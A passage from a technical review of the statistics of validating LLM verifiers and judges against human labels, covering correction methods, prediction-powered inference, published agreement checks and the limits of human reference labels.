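With the adjusted counts, the 95% interval for the model's true accuracy runs from 74.2% to 85.1%. It hardly changes with the number of answers the verifier grades:

| Answers graded automatically | Interval that ignores verifier errors | Interval with Lee and colleagues' adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 77.5% to 82.5% | 73.4% to 85.6% |
| 20,000 | 79.4% to 80.6% | 74.2% to 85.1% |
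| No limit | 80% exactly | 74.2% to 85.0% |

More human labels narrow the interval. If the verifier matched 200 out of 200 human labels, 160 on correct answers and 40 on incorrect ones, the interval for 20,000 answers would run from 78.5% to 81.4%. If it matched 500 out of 500 in the same proportion, the interval would run from 79.2% to 80.8%.

After a perfect sample, the width of the interval comes entirely from the imaginary mismatches, and adding exactly one to each group is a choice. That choice gives the same average error rate as a uniform prior, which is probably pessimistic about a capable verifier. Lee and colleagues' simulations don't settle how well the method works in this case. The intervals contained the true accuracy close to 95% of the time, but the simulated judges had sensitivities and specificities of 0.7 or 0.9, with 200 or 500 human labels.

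A cruder calculation supports the result, though. The score and the true accuracy can't differ by more than the share of wrong verdicts. If that share is at most 5.8%, a score of 80% implies a true accuracy between 74.2% and 85.8% on the 20,000 answers. The separate limits for each kind of error give a similar range. If the verifier accepted 25.9% of incorrect answers and made no wrong rejections, a score of 80% would mean a true accuracy of 73.0%. If it rejected 7.2% of correct answers and made no wrong acceptances, the true accuracy would be 86.2%.

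The verifier is still useful because it halves the width of the Wilson interval for the model's accuracy, roughly as much as quadrupling the number of human labels would. Without it, the researchers would have only the 50 human labels, 40 of them "correct", and the interval would run from about 67% to 89%.

Researchers who can choose how many answers of each kind to label can use another of Lee and colleagues' formulas. It starts from a pilot sample with ten answers of each kind and assigns more of the remaining labels to the kind on which the verifier errs more. If the verifier makes no errors in the pilot, there is no such difference to use. For a score of 80% and a budget of 50 labels, the formula then gives 40 correct answers and 10 incorrect ones, the same split as in the running example.

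### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference is a newer way to combine many automatic verdicts with a few human labels. It skips sensitivity and specificity and estimates the average error directly:

estimate = acceptance rate on all answers + average of (human label − verdict) on the validation sample

Here "correct" counts as 1 and "incorrect" as 0. If the verifier accepts too many answers, the second term is negative and lowers the score by the right amount on average.

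In the running example, all 50 differences are zero, so the estimate is 80%. The usual error bar for the second term is also zero, because it depends on how much the differences vary. The method then gives 80% ± 0.6 points, the same as the uncorrected score. If the verifier had wrongly accepted one of the 50 answers, the estimate would have been 78%, with an error bar of about ±4 points. A perfect sample therefore gives an interval about seven times narrower than a sample with a single mismatch, although the two samples provide nearly the same evidence.

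A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the verifier's contribution by a weight λ and chooses λ to minimise the variance:

estimate = accuracy in the validation sample + λ × (acceptance rate on all answers − acceptance rate in the validation sample)

If the verdicts are only weakly related to correctness, λ falls towards 0 and the estimate relies on the human labels alone. After a perfect sample, λ is almost exactly 1, so the refinement doesn't account for the missing uncertainty.

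Prediction-powered inference also requires the validation sample to resemble the full set in its share of correct answers. Lee and colleagues show that the estimate is otherwise biased. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, and the model is right on half of the answers in the full set. The judge then accepts 60% of them. If only a quarter of the labelled answers are correct, the judge accepts 45% of those, so the second term is 25% − 45% = −20 points and the estimate is 40%. The Rogan–Gladen formula gives the true 50%, because sensitivity and specificity don't depend on the mix of answers. This bias doesn't arise in the running example, because the researchers drew the 50 labelled answers at random from the same 20,000.

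The method doesn't always save labels either. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) tried it with LLM judges that give numerical ratings. The intervals were 1% to 12% wider than those from the human labels alone, even with a tuned weight. The judges predicted the human ratings no better than a simple model based on word frequencies in the response.

### When a verifier saves human labels

Instead of validating a verifier, researchers can use direct auditing, in which people label a random sample of a model's answers and the researchers report the share that is correct. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) compares how many human labels each approach needs for the same precision.

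They used 8,000 questions from MMLU-Pro and 1,000 from MMMU-Pro, a similar benchmark with images. Both are multiple-choice, so a program could check the answers, and its results stood in for human labels. On each benchmark, eight models answered the questions, and each model also judged the answers of the other seven. This gave 56 pairs of answering model and judge, with more than 410,000 verdicts on MMLU-Pro and almost 56,000 on MMMU-Pro. The judges saw the question, the options and the chosen answer, but no reference answer.

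For each pair, Choi and colleagues divided the labels that direct auditing needs by the labels that the judge needs. In terms of the judge's sensitivity s and its wrong acceptance rate α, the ratio is

θ(1 − θ)(s − α)² / [ θ√(s(1 − s)) + (1 − θ)√(α(1 − α)) ]²

A ratio above 1 means the judge saves labels. Only 6 of the 56 pairs on MMLU-Pro had a ratio above 1, and none on MMMU-Pro did. The highest ratio was 1.45, for GPT-5.5 judging answers from Llama-3.1-8B.

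The judges mostly accepted correct answers, but several also accepted many incorrect ones, so their s − α was small. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.5 accepted 84.4% of correct answers and 40.2% of incorrect ones. For a model that is right half the time, those rates give a ratio of about 0.27, so using the judge would take nearly four times as many human labels as direct auditing.

Raw agreement hides this problem when the answering model is strong. Claude Sonnet 5's verdicts on GPT-5.5's MMLU-Pro answers were right 84% of the time, but the ratio was only 0.25. GPT-5.5 had answered 80.5% of the questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been right almost as often.

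The comparison favours the judges in some ways. It assumes unlimited free verdicts and the best possible split of labels between correct and incorrect answers, and it leaves out the labels needed to find enough answers of each kind. When Choi and colleagues added the cost of running the judges, each of the six favourable pairs saved money only if a human label cost more than a threshold, which ranged from about $0.09 to $21.55 across the pairs.

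In another way it is harsh, because the judges had to work out the right answer themselves. The same formula gives very different results for verifiers with a reference answer. The ratio is about 21 for the Olympiad verifier described earlier, which had a sensitivity of 98.5% and a specificity of 99.6%, and roughly 1.4 for the legal verifier, which wrongly rejected 15% of correct answers. A good verifier with a reference answer can therefore save many labels, while a mediocre one may save almost none.

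Lee and colleagues reach a compatible result with slightly different assumptions. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, a judge cannot beat human labels alone at any model accuracy unless both exceed about 85%. For a model with 80% accuracy, they must exceed 89%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two responses, was good enough for the comparison they examined. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, another preference benchmark.

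In the running example, s = 1 and α = 0, so the denominator is zero and the ratio is infinite. The formula therefore can't be used with these values to estimate how many labels the verifier saves. With Lee and colleagues' adjusted estimates, the ratio is about 4, in line with the halved interval above.

### Comparing two models

Researchers often care less about a model's exact score than about whether it beats another model. If the verifier has the same sensitivity and specificity for both, its errors are fairly harmless. The difference between the two scores is then

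p_A − p_B = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × (θ_A − θ_B)

so the verifier understates the gap but doesn't reverse it, as long as it is better than chance. With a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 90%, a true gap of 5 points appears as 4.4.

But the error rates may differ between models. Suppose A and B both answer 80% of questions correctly, and the verifier never accepts an incorrect answer. It accepts all of B's correct answers but rejects 5% of A's, perhaps because A writes its answers in a form the verifier handles badly. B then scores 80% and A scores 76%. With 20,000 answers from each model, the textbook error bar on the difference is less than one point, so B's four-point lead looks conclusive even though the models are equally good.

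Researchers could easily miss this with a small validation sample. If they label 25 answers from each model, about 20 of A's will be correct, and the verifier has a 36% chance of accepting all 20. If they label only B's answers, they can't detect the problem.

The Rogan–Gladen correction doesn't remove the gap if it uses the same error rates for both models. With B's rates, which are perfect, the scores stay at 76% and 80%. With A's sensitivity of 95%, they become 80% and 84.2%, and the gap grows slightly. Correcting each model's score with its own rates brings both to 80%.

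Differences like this occur in practice between prompts as well as between models. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, Crayton (2026) asked six models about films, cities and scientists that don't exist, under six prompt conditions. An automatic scorer marked whether each response made an unsupported claim. The scorer's overall F1, an average of precision and recall, was 0.916 on a balanced sample of 288 responses. But the scorer wrongly flagged 1 of 38 acceptable responses under one prompt (2.6%) and 7 of 21 under another (33.3%).

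With so few responses per prompt, a statistical test could not rule out that the rates were equal. Crayton therefore compared the scorer with a reference rater on 300 matched cases. According to the scorer, a prompt expressing confidence in the model's knowledge raised the rate of unsupported claims by 9.3 points over a neutral prompt. According to the reference rater, the increase was 2.3 points, and its interval included zero. Two other comparisons kept their direction. The reference rater was itself a language model, so the study shows that two automatic graders disagreed but can't establish which was right.

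Crayton also tried correcting one of the other comparisons with separate error rates for each prompt, estimated from 48 responses each. This changed the scorer's difference from 11.3 points to 3.2, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7. The reference rater's difference was 7.0 points. Separate rates avoid the bias, but the estimate was too imprecise to use.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied the same trade-off with simulations and real data. Fiedler measures a judge's quality with Youden's J, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1, the denominator of the Rogan–Gladen formula. In the simulations, one model was truly 5 points more accurate than the other. When the judge was poor, with a J of 0.3 for the weaker model and 0.6 for the stronger one, correcting both scores with shared error rates gave an estimated gap further from the truth than the raw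 gap, and its interval contained the true value less often. PPI++ with labels from each model was much more stable.

The most striking failure comes from real data, on biology questions from MMLU-Pro. The models were Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and Gemma was truly 4.8 points more accurate. Two LLM judges read each model's reasoning with the final answer letter removed, and they had no reference answer. Mistral Large recognised 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. The table gives the estimates of Gemma's lead in percentage points, with 95% intervals:

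| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++, labels from both models | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

The raw scores put the wrong model ahead, and the shared correction made the error larger, because with shared rates the specificities cancel out and the corrected gap is the raw gap divided by J. For Mistral Large on Qwen's answers, J was 0.38, so a gap of −12.7 became about −33. Separate Rogan–Gladen corrections gave intervals too wide to be useful. PPI++ used no more labels than the shared correction and put the right model ahead, but it overstated the lead.

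Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, with an interval for the difference. For the biology questions the difference was clearly not zero, so researchers would have had reason not to share the error rates. On the mathematics questions, however, this check would have missed the problem, because the interval for the difference in J included zero for both judges. The true difference between the two models was only 0.3 points, but the shared correction put Gemma behind by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and the interval for each deficit excluded zero.

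These judges were far worse than a typical verifier with a reference answer. When J is close to 1, dividing by it amplifies very little, but the correction can still add more noise than it removes. Lee and colleagues ranked six models on Chatbot Arena by their win rates, using 10% of the human labels to estimate the judge's errors. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the raw scores produced the right ranking in 86% of trials, compared with only 46% for the corrected scores. With 40% of the labels, the correction raised the share of trials with the right ranking from 61% to 75%.

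In the running example, suppose the researchers check the verifier separately on two models, with 50 labels for each, and every verdict matches the human label. The models score 80% and 76%. By Lee and colleagues' method, each score is uncertain by about 5 points, so the 4-point gap between them is uncertain by almost 8. Despite the perfect agreement, the researchers can't conclude that the first model is better unless they assume that the verifier's error rates are nearly the same for both models, and 50 labels per model are too few to show that.

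## Comparisons between verifiers and human graders

The sample of 50 in the running example is invented, but some published checks have had similar results. A few found complete agreement, usually on part of their material. Others found disagreements, but none in which the model accepted something that people had rejected. Larger checks of correct-or-incorrect verdicts mostly found both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections, with errors on 1% to 12% of answers. Some of the models in these checks graded things like data files or customer-service replies rather than answers against a reference, so "judge" describes them better than "verifier".

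### Checks that found no wrong acceptances

The judge in *D3-Gym* decided whether the output files of data-analysis programs were complete and plausible. As described earlier, it disagreed with a human annotator on 4 of 52 outputs, and all four were wrong rejections. The paper gives no table of counts, but only two tables fit the figures it reports, and they differ by a single output:

| | Human label: valid | Human label: invalid |
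|---|---|---|
| Judge: valid | 26 or 27 | 0 |
| Judge: invalid | 4 | 22 or 21 |

The judge rejected all 21 or 22 invalid outputs. By the formula for a perfect sample, it could still accept about 13% of invalid outputs in general.

The share of accepted outputs that are invalid matters more to people using the collection. All 26 or 27 accepted outputs in the sample were valid, which puts an upper limit of about 11% on that share. If the labelled outputs are typical of the rest, up to about 60 of the collection's 565 tasks could rest on invalid outputs. The sample therefore does not establish the paper's conclusion that the judge lets no low-quality outputs through.

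A grader can also avoid wrong acceptances by accepting almost nothing. *D3-Gym* reports a separate test in which a language model wrote scripts to grade 424 solutions. With the simplest prompting method, the scripts rejected all 424, including every solution that human-written scripts passed. Their specificity was therefore 100%, and their agreement with the human-written scripts was still 86.1% because most of the solutions were wrong. The method that the researchers adopted accepted 66% of the passing solutions, but its agreement was only slightly higher, at 87.5%.

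Banerjee, Lan and Cao (2026), in *CRM-Agent-Bench*, tested AI agents that handle customer requests. A language model judged whether the agents' replies met set criteria. Two people then rated each of 108 replies without seeing the judge's verdict:

| | Both raters: pass | Both raters: fail | Raters disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: pass (57) | 54 | 0 | 3 |
| Judge: fail (51) | 4 | 38 | 9 |

The judge accepted none of the 38 replies that both raters failed. The usual upper limit for 0 out of 38, 7.6%, doesn't apply here because the researchers selected replies partly by the judge's verdict, to make sure of having enough failures. In another run of the benchmark, with six agents, the judge accepted 2,195 of 2,412 replies (91%), but accepted replies make up only about half of this sample. An incorrect reply was therefore much less likely to be sampled if the judge had accepted it than if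 the judge had rejected it.

A sample drawn by verdict supports limits for each verdict. The raters agreed on 54 of the accepted replies and passed all of them, so up to 5.4% of accepted replies could be incorrect. Suppose the same rates hold in the run with 91% acceptance:

- Wrongly accepted replies could be 5.4% of 91%, or 4.9% of all replies.
- Rightly rejected replies would be 38/42 of the remaining 9%, or 8.1% of all replies.
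- The judge could then be accepting 4.9 out of every 13 incorrect replies, or 38%.

The true rate is probably much lower, but this sample can't show it. The sample makes wrong rejections look too common. The judge rejected 4 (7%) of the 58 replies that both raters passed. In the run with 91% acceptance, the same calculation gives less than 1%. Both estimates leave out the replies on which the raters disagreed. Banerjee and colleagues warn that the judge's 92 matches on 96 jointly rated replies are "a sample count, not an accuracy" for the benchmark.

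*VeriWeb* compared its LLM judge with human graders on 50 responses, ten from each of five bands of the judge's 0-to-10 scores. Agreement was perfect in the top band, where all ten responses that the judge scored from 8 to 10 also got a human score in that range. With only ten responses, the upper limit on the disagreement rate in that band is 26%.

Agreement was also good in the lowest band, at eight responses out of ten, but poor in the three middle bands. Over the whole sample, people and the judge chose the same band for only 24 of the 50 responses, and people chose a higher band for the other 26. Of the ten responses that the judge scored from 6 to 8, people put nine in the top band. If a score of 8 or more counted as a success, the judge would not wrongly accept any responses in this sample, but it would accept only 10 of the 19 that people considered successful. The paper correctly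 emphasises that 92% of the judge's scores were within two points of the human score. Whether a two-point difference matters depends on whether anyone turns the scores into a pass or a fail.

### Complete agreement on part of a sample

*When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* includes a perfect result on a reasonably large group of answers. The verifier was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the 400 answers came from GPT-4o and from Gemini 2.5 Flash itself. The researchers took 80 answers from each of five datasets, half of which the verifier had accepted and half of which it had rejected. Two people labelled all of them blind. The table shows how often the verifier disagreed with each person:

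| Dataset (80 answers each) | Disagreements with first annotator | Disagreements with second annotator |
|---|---|---|
| OpenR1-Math (mathematics) | 0 | 1 |
| BigMath (mathematics) | 1 | 2 |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 1 | 3 |
| HotpotQA (factual questions) | 1 | 7 |
| SimpleQA (factual questions) | 2 | 2 |
| All | 5 of 400 | 15 of 400 |

The verifier matched the first annotator on all 80 answers from OpenR1-Math, which puts the upper limit on its error rate at 3.7% for answers with the same even split of verdicts. Measured against the second annotator, who disagreed on one answer, the limit is 5.8%.

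The first annotator's labels don't show that the verifier is especially good at OpenR1-Math, because the five disagreements are spread almost evenly across the datasets. If the verifier's error rate were 1.25% on every dataset, each group of 80 would have a 37% chance of being perfect, and the chance that at least one of the five is perfect would be about 90%. HotpotQA stands out only in the second annotator's labels, so the difficulty may lie in the questions or the labels.

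*Grounded or Guessing?* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, shows the same pattern. In a blind check balanced by verdict, the verifier matched the human label on 342 of 348 answers. All six disagreements were on three of the seven datasets, and agreement was perfect on the other four. If the error rate were 1.7% on every dataset, with about 50 answers in each, about three datasets would show perfect agreement by chance, so four is not surprising.

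The differences are harder to attribute to chance in *Hippo* (2026), which studies agents that operate websites. A judge reviewed records of the agents' actions, and two people assessed 200 of these records. The judge matched the human labels on all 40 records from a shopping site and all 40 from a copy of Reddit, but on only 84.6% of those from a map site. Across all sites, it disagreed with the human labels on 11 of 194 records, or 5.7%. At that rate, it would match all the labels in a group of 40 only about 10% of the time, so two perfect groups suggest that the judge is better on some sites than on others. The 194 records exclude six on which the two people disagreed or could not decide. These were probably among the hardest, so excluding them may make the judge look better.

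| Check | Part with complete agreement | Upper limit for that part | Disagreements in the whole check |
|---|---|---|---|
| *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*, first annotator | 80 mathematics answers | 3.7% | 5 of 400 |
| *Grounded or Guessing?* | Four datasets of about 50 answers | about 6% each | 6 of 348 |
| *Hippo* | Two websites with 40 records each | 7.2% each | 11 of 194 |
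| *VeriWeb* | 10 top-scoring responses | 25.9% | 26 of 50 |

These papers all also published results for the whole check. A paper that tested only OpenR1-Math, or only the shopping site, could have truthfully reported 100% agreement. In *MemoReason*, described earlier, the verifier matched an annotator on all 200 answers in the check. That gives an upper limit of 1.5% on the overall error rate, the lowest limit from any perfect result here.

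### Short answers with a reference

Verifiers come closest to complete agreement with human graders when they compare a short answer with a reference answer. Chandak and colleagues had people grade four leading models' responses to questions from MMLU-Pro and from GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. They compared the human grades with those of language models that saw the reference answer and of language models that didn't.

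When given the reference answer, recent models, even the small open-weight Qwen3-4B, agreed with a human grader about as well as two human graders agreed with each other. Much larger models did worse without the reference. More than 80% of the errors that the strongest judges made without a reference were wrong acceptances, so these judges tended to accept plausible but incorrect answers.

The effect of giving a verifier the reference answer is clearest on the MATH benchmark, where exact rules replaced human labels. DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) had a Scott's pi of 0.98 when given the reference answer and 0.72 without it. The 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 reached 0.97 with the reference. Evidently, a small model can compare two answers well even when it could not solve the problem itself.

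This result covers only questions with a single correct answer, because Chandak and colleagues left out the rest. It also depends on recent models. Llama 2 7B Chat, released in July 2023, agreed with human graders about as poorly as multiple-choice scoring did. Early studies of LLM judges are therefore a poor guide to current verifiers, and a good result for a current verifier may not hold for an older or weaker one.

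The 400-answer check described above supports the same conclusion. Its verifier agreed with the two annotators on 98.8% and 96.2% of answers, with kappas of 0.97 and 0.93. The verifier also showed no sign of favouring its own model's answers. Its agreement with the first annotator was 98.5% on answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash and 99.0% on those from GPT-4o, a difference of one answer in 200.

*DocScope* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses questions about long documents with charts and tables. The reference answers are short, averaging about five tokens (words or parts of words). The study compared five language models' grades with human labels on 150 answers. The models agreed with the human labels on 96.0% to 97.3% of the answers, and the best model, Qwen3.6-Plus, had a kappa of 0.95.

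Feng and colleagues chose Qwen3.6-Plus as their verifier because it had the best agreement and a low cost. But the difference between 96.0% and 97.3% is two answers out of 150, too few to rank the models, so the low cost is a better reason for the choice. Qwen3.6-Plus made four errors in 150, which puts the upper limit on its error rate at 6.0%. That limit doesn't account for its having been picked as the best of five on the same answers.

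The method of verification mattered much more than the choice of model. Feng and colleagues also tried an older procedure on the same answers, in which GPT-4o first extracts the final answer and a second step applies different checks to numbers, text and lists. This procedure was about 80% accurate. They suspect that the extraction step has trouble with long explanations and with final answers that a response only implies. A single model that reads the question, the reference and the whole response doesn't have to extract an answer first.

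### Longer answers and more complicated judgements

Agreement tends to fall when the grader has to do more than compare two short answers. *DocScope* shows this within a single project, because it also used language models for two other tasks:

| Task | Best model's agreement with people | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Does the answer match the reference? | 97.3% | 0.95 |
| Does the response support a given fact with evidence from the right page? | 95.4% | 0.88 |
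| Does the response mark the right area of the page? | 89.5% | 0.82 |

People also agreed with each other less often on the second and third tasks than on the first, so the models aren't the only reason for the lower agreement. For the second task, the researchers saved money by giving the model several facts at once, which lowered agreement from 95.4% to 93.1%. Testing only the more expensive version would have overstated the reliability of the one they used.

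A reference answer doesn't guarantee agreement near 97%. *AMA-Bench* (2026), which tests how well AI agents remember what happened earlier in a long task, checked its verifier on 300 answers, 50 from each of six subsets. At least two people labelled each answer, and a third settled disagreements. The verifier, Qwen3-32B, had the question and the reference answer but agreed with the human labels on only 92.7% of the answers, making 22 errors. The model's size is probably not the main reason, because a much smaller model from the same family did well in Chandak and colleagues' tests. The answers may be harder to compare.

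Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *LongDS-Bench*, had agents carry out data analyses of about 33 requests each, in which later requests depended on earlier results. The verifier, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, checked whether each answer was consistent with the reference in meaning and in its numbers, with a small tolerance where an agent had trained a statistical model. In a blind check of 450 answers, people agreed with the verifier on 419, or 93.1%. It wrongly accepted 22 answers and wrongly rejected 9.

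The reported kappa of 0.86 implies that the verifier accepted about half of the 450 answers. People therefore rejected 9–10% of the answers it accepted and accepted about 4% of those it rejected. This verifier was too lenient more often than too strict, unlike the graders in *D3-Gym*, *CRM-Agent-Bench*, *VeriWeb* and *Beyond Case Law*. Researchers can't assume that a verifier will err towards strictness just because others have.

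A grader has more chances to make a mistake when an answer must meet many requirements. *VADE* (2026), a system for producing professional tasks in finance and law, splits each answer into about ten separately scored items and passes the answer only if every item passes. The researchers selected 60 answers, half of which the LLM judge had passed and half of which it had failed. Reviewers with finance and legal backgrounds then graded these answers without seeing the judge's decisions.

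The judge and the reviewers agreed on 96.7% of the 632 items but on only 81.7% of the 60 whole answers. They disagreed on 21 items, and a single disagreement can reverse the verdict on an answer. With ten items per answer and a 3.3% disagreement rate, about 30% of answers would contain at least one disagreement if disagreements were independent. A disagreement doesn't always change the verdict, since another item may have failed anyway. The verdicts differed on 11 of the 60 answers.

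Even the 96.7% agreement makes the judge look better than it is, because reviewers passed most of the items and agreement on those makes up most of the total. The judge passed 13 of the 51 items that the reviewers failed, or about a quarter. The kappa for items is 0.77, much lower than the raw agreement would suggest.

Some fairly open-ended judgements do reach high agreement. *Weakness Localization Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on improving what language models know, uses a judge that gives each response several scores from 0 to 10 and passes it if every score is at least 6. People applied the same criteria blind to 100 responses from each of two benchmarks, and agreed with the judge's pass or fail on 98% and 96%. One reason may be that a pass mark hides most differences in the scores. An 8 from the judge and a 10 from a person both meet the pass mark, whereas in *VeriWeb*'s comparison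 many differences of that size moved a response into another band.

The largest comparison is *Judge's Verdict* (2025), which tested 54 language models on 1,994 answers from six question-answering benchmarks, with three expert annotators for each answer. The best kappas were about 0.81, well below the 0.93 to 0.97 in the studies of short answers. With almost 2,000 answers, the gap is too large to be sampling error, though kappas from different studies aren't strictly comparable because they depend on the mix of correct and incorrect answers.

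### What a sample of 50 would have missed

The next table shows the chance that each of these larger checks would have found no disagreement if it had used only 50 answers, drawn at random from the same material. The calculation uses the disagreement rate observed in each check as the true rate. The table covers the checks with at least 150 labelled items and at least one disagreement.

| Check | Disagreements | Rate | Chance of none in 50 |
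|---|---|---|---|
| Luong and colleagues, Olympiad answers | 9 of 800 | 1.1% | 57% |
| *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*, first annotator | 5 of 400 | 1.3% | 53% |
| *Grounded or Guessing?* | 6 of 348 | 1.7% | 42% |
| *DocScope*, best model | 4 of 150 | 2.7% | 26% |
| *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*, second annotator | 15 of 400 | 3.8% | 15% |
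| *Hippo* | 11 of 194 | 5.7% | 5% |
| *LongDS-Bench* | 31 of 450 | 6.9% | 3% |
| *AMA-Bench* | 22 of 300 | 7.3% | 2% |

In the first three checks, a sample of 50 would have shown perfect agreement about half the time. The verifiers in those checks are among the best tested against human graders, and all of them make mistakes. A perfect result on a sample of 50 isn't enough to distinguish such a verifier from a flawless one.

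A perfect sample helps distinguish these verifiers from the ones at the bottom of the table, since it is about 20 times as likely with the Olympiad verifier as with the one in *LongDS-Bench*.

The second and fifth rows describe the same verifier and the same 400 answers, and differ only in the annotator. Between them, the disagreement rate triples and the chance of a perfect result on 50 answers drops from 53% to 15%, so a perfect result can depend on who labelled the answers.

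The table probably makes verifiers look better than they typically are. Researchers who find poor agreement are likely to improve the prompt or switch to another model before they publish, and some never report a check.

Small samples are even worse at revealing wrong acceptances, the rarer kind of error. The Olympiad verifier wrongly accepted one of 800 answers, so a random sample of 50 would leave out that answer 94% of the time. In *Beyond Case Law*, the verifier wrongly rejected more than one answer in ten and wrongly accepted 0.9% of all answers. A sample of 50 would almost certainly have included a disagreement with people, but it would have had a 64% chance of containing no wrong acceptances, and the researchers might have concluded that the verifier was only ever too strict. They would need to label about 330 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one wrong acceptance at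 that rate.

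## How far human judgements can serve as the standard

The error rates and upper limits above all depend on the human labels being right, but people make mistakes. The two annotators who labelled the 400 answers from five datasets, for example, can't both have been right every time. Even a careful label can be the wrong standard, because people who mark an answer "correct" may be judging different things.

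### Matching, truth and sound reasoning

A person labelling a response can judge whether it matches the reference answer, whether it is true, or whether its reasoning is sound. These judgements usually agree, but not if the reference answer is wrong or a bad argument reaches the right result. For example, the probability of getting at least one head in two tosses of a fair coin is 3/4, but a response could give that answer with unsound reasoning, or be compared with a reference answer that is wrong.

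| Response | Reference answer | Matches? | True? | Sound? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "One of the four outcomes has no heads, so 3/4" | 3/4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Three of the four outcomes include a tail, so 3/4" | 3/4 | Yes | Yes | No |
| "One of the four outcomes has no heads, so 3/4" | 2/3 (faulty) | No | Yes | Yes |
| "You can get no heads, one or two, so 2/3" | 2/3 (faulty) | Yes | No | No |

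People who label a validation sample normally work from the reference answer, so their labels test how well the verifier matches answers to that reference. To judge whether an answer is true, they would have to solve the problem themselves or check someone else's solution, which takes far more time and expertise.

Human judges would have to follow the whole argument to judge the reasoning. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, cites earlier work in which leading models often gave invalid arguments for correct final answers. Complete agreement on final answers is therefore no evidence that the reasoning behind accepted answers is sound. This matters if someone plans to train a model on the full responses.

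### Faulty reference answers

With a faulty reference answer such as 2/3, a careful person and an accurate verifier will agree on the wrong verdict.

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of six physics benchmarks by physicists, who found many wrong reference answers. One question, from the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, asks for the ratio of two quantities that can't be negative, but its reference answer was −√2. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol answered 2 − √2, which the reviewer confirmed as correct.

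That benchmark has 202 physics questions without images, and on 98 of them the grader rejected every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol. Reviewers attributed 86 of the 98 cases to the question or its reference answer, 4 to the grader and 8 to the model. The grader's share may be higher, because reviewers recorded only one cause per question and a faulty question took precedence. People who only compared responses with reference answers would probably have agreed with the grader on most of the 98, so the grader would have looked excellent.

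The audit's reviewers looked only at rejected answers, on this benchmark and three others, so they could not find incorrect answers that matched a faulty reference. They also saw a preliminary review written by an AI. Two reviewers examined 196 of the 250 rejected questions and named the same cause for only 140 (71%) of those 196. Most of their disagreements were over whether to blame the benchmark or the grader. They agreed 89% of the time on whether the model was at fault.

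Reference answers can be wrong even when experts write the problems and the comparison is exact. For *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), physicists contributed 50 unpublished research problems with solutions. Chandra and colleagues had the problems rewritten to have numerical answers because they considered an LLM judge an additional source of error. At first, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seemed to get several problems wrong. When the team consulted the contributors, subtle errors turned up in the original solutions, and Astra's answers matched the corrected ones. Its final score was 49 out of 50.

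With 50 problems, each faulty solution would have lowered the model's score by two points. Checking the grader against the reference answers could not have found these errors, because the grader was applying the references correctly. After the final runs, Chandra and colleagues also discovered that two problems did not fully specify their conventions, and they accepted the models' alternative answers.

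The paper describes this re-examination only for answers first marked wrong. Answers first marked right needed it less, because when two people or models independently arrive at the same hard-to-guess number, both are probably right. But many of the problems adapt published calculations, so a contributor and a model could both copy an error from the same source.

Faulty reference answers distort scores more as models improve. Suppose 5% of reference answers are wrong, the verifier matches responses to references perfectly, and no incorrect response agrees with a faulty reference. A model that is right on 80% of questions scores 76%, and about one in six of its rejected answers is correct. A model that is right on 95% scores about 90%, and about half of its rejected answers are correct.

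In the running example, a sample of 50 would include two or three questions with faulty references, and the researchers would count them all as matches. The 5.8% limit covers only disagreements with the human labels. Adding the 5% of faulty references raises the limit on false verdicts to 10.8%, or about 2,160 of the 20,000.

### Labelling procedures that raise agreement

Researchers can also raise agreement, often unintentionally, by how they collect labels. For example, asking people whether the verifier's verdict is right is faster than blind labelling, but seeing the verdict may anchor their judgement.

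Langner, Eliasz and colleagues (2025), in *Divide, Cache, Conquer*, had annotators work both with and without seeing a language model's labels. The model had marked which of 24 emotions and other qualities applied to short Polish texts. Two annotators first corrected its labels on 40 texts, and agreement was between 70% and 80%, both between the annotators and with the model. When they worked without seeing the labels, agreement fell slightly and the work took about 50% longer, so Langner and colleagues went back to showing the labels for another 160 texts.

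This is weak evidence that anchoring is harmless. The paper gives no figure for the blind condition, and two annotators and 40 texts are too few to measure a small effect. Judging emotions is also much more subjective than comparing an answer with a reference. Even a small effect can matter when the claim is perfect agreement. If one answer in 50 would have been a mismatch with blind labelling, the upper limit on the error rate should be 9.1% instead of 5.8%.

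Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RAG in Long Videos*, used a language model to judge answers to questions about videos. Two annotators saw each answer along with the reference answer and the judge's verdict, and independently decided whether the verdict was right. The paper reports that annotators upheld 99.0% of 300 verdicts, but it counts a verdict as rejected only if both annotators objected, which happened three times. The other reported figures imply that exactly one annotator objected to another 19, so both accepted 278, or 92.7%.

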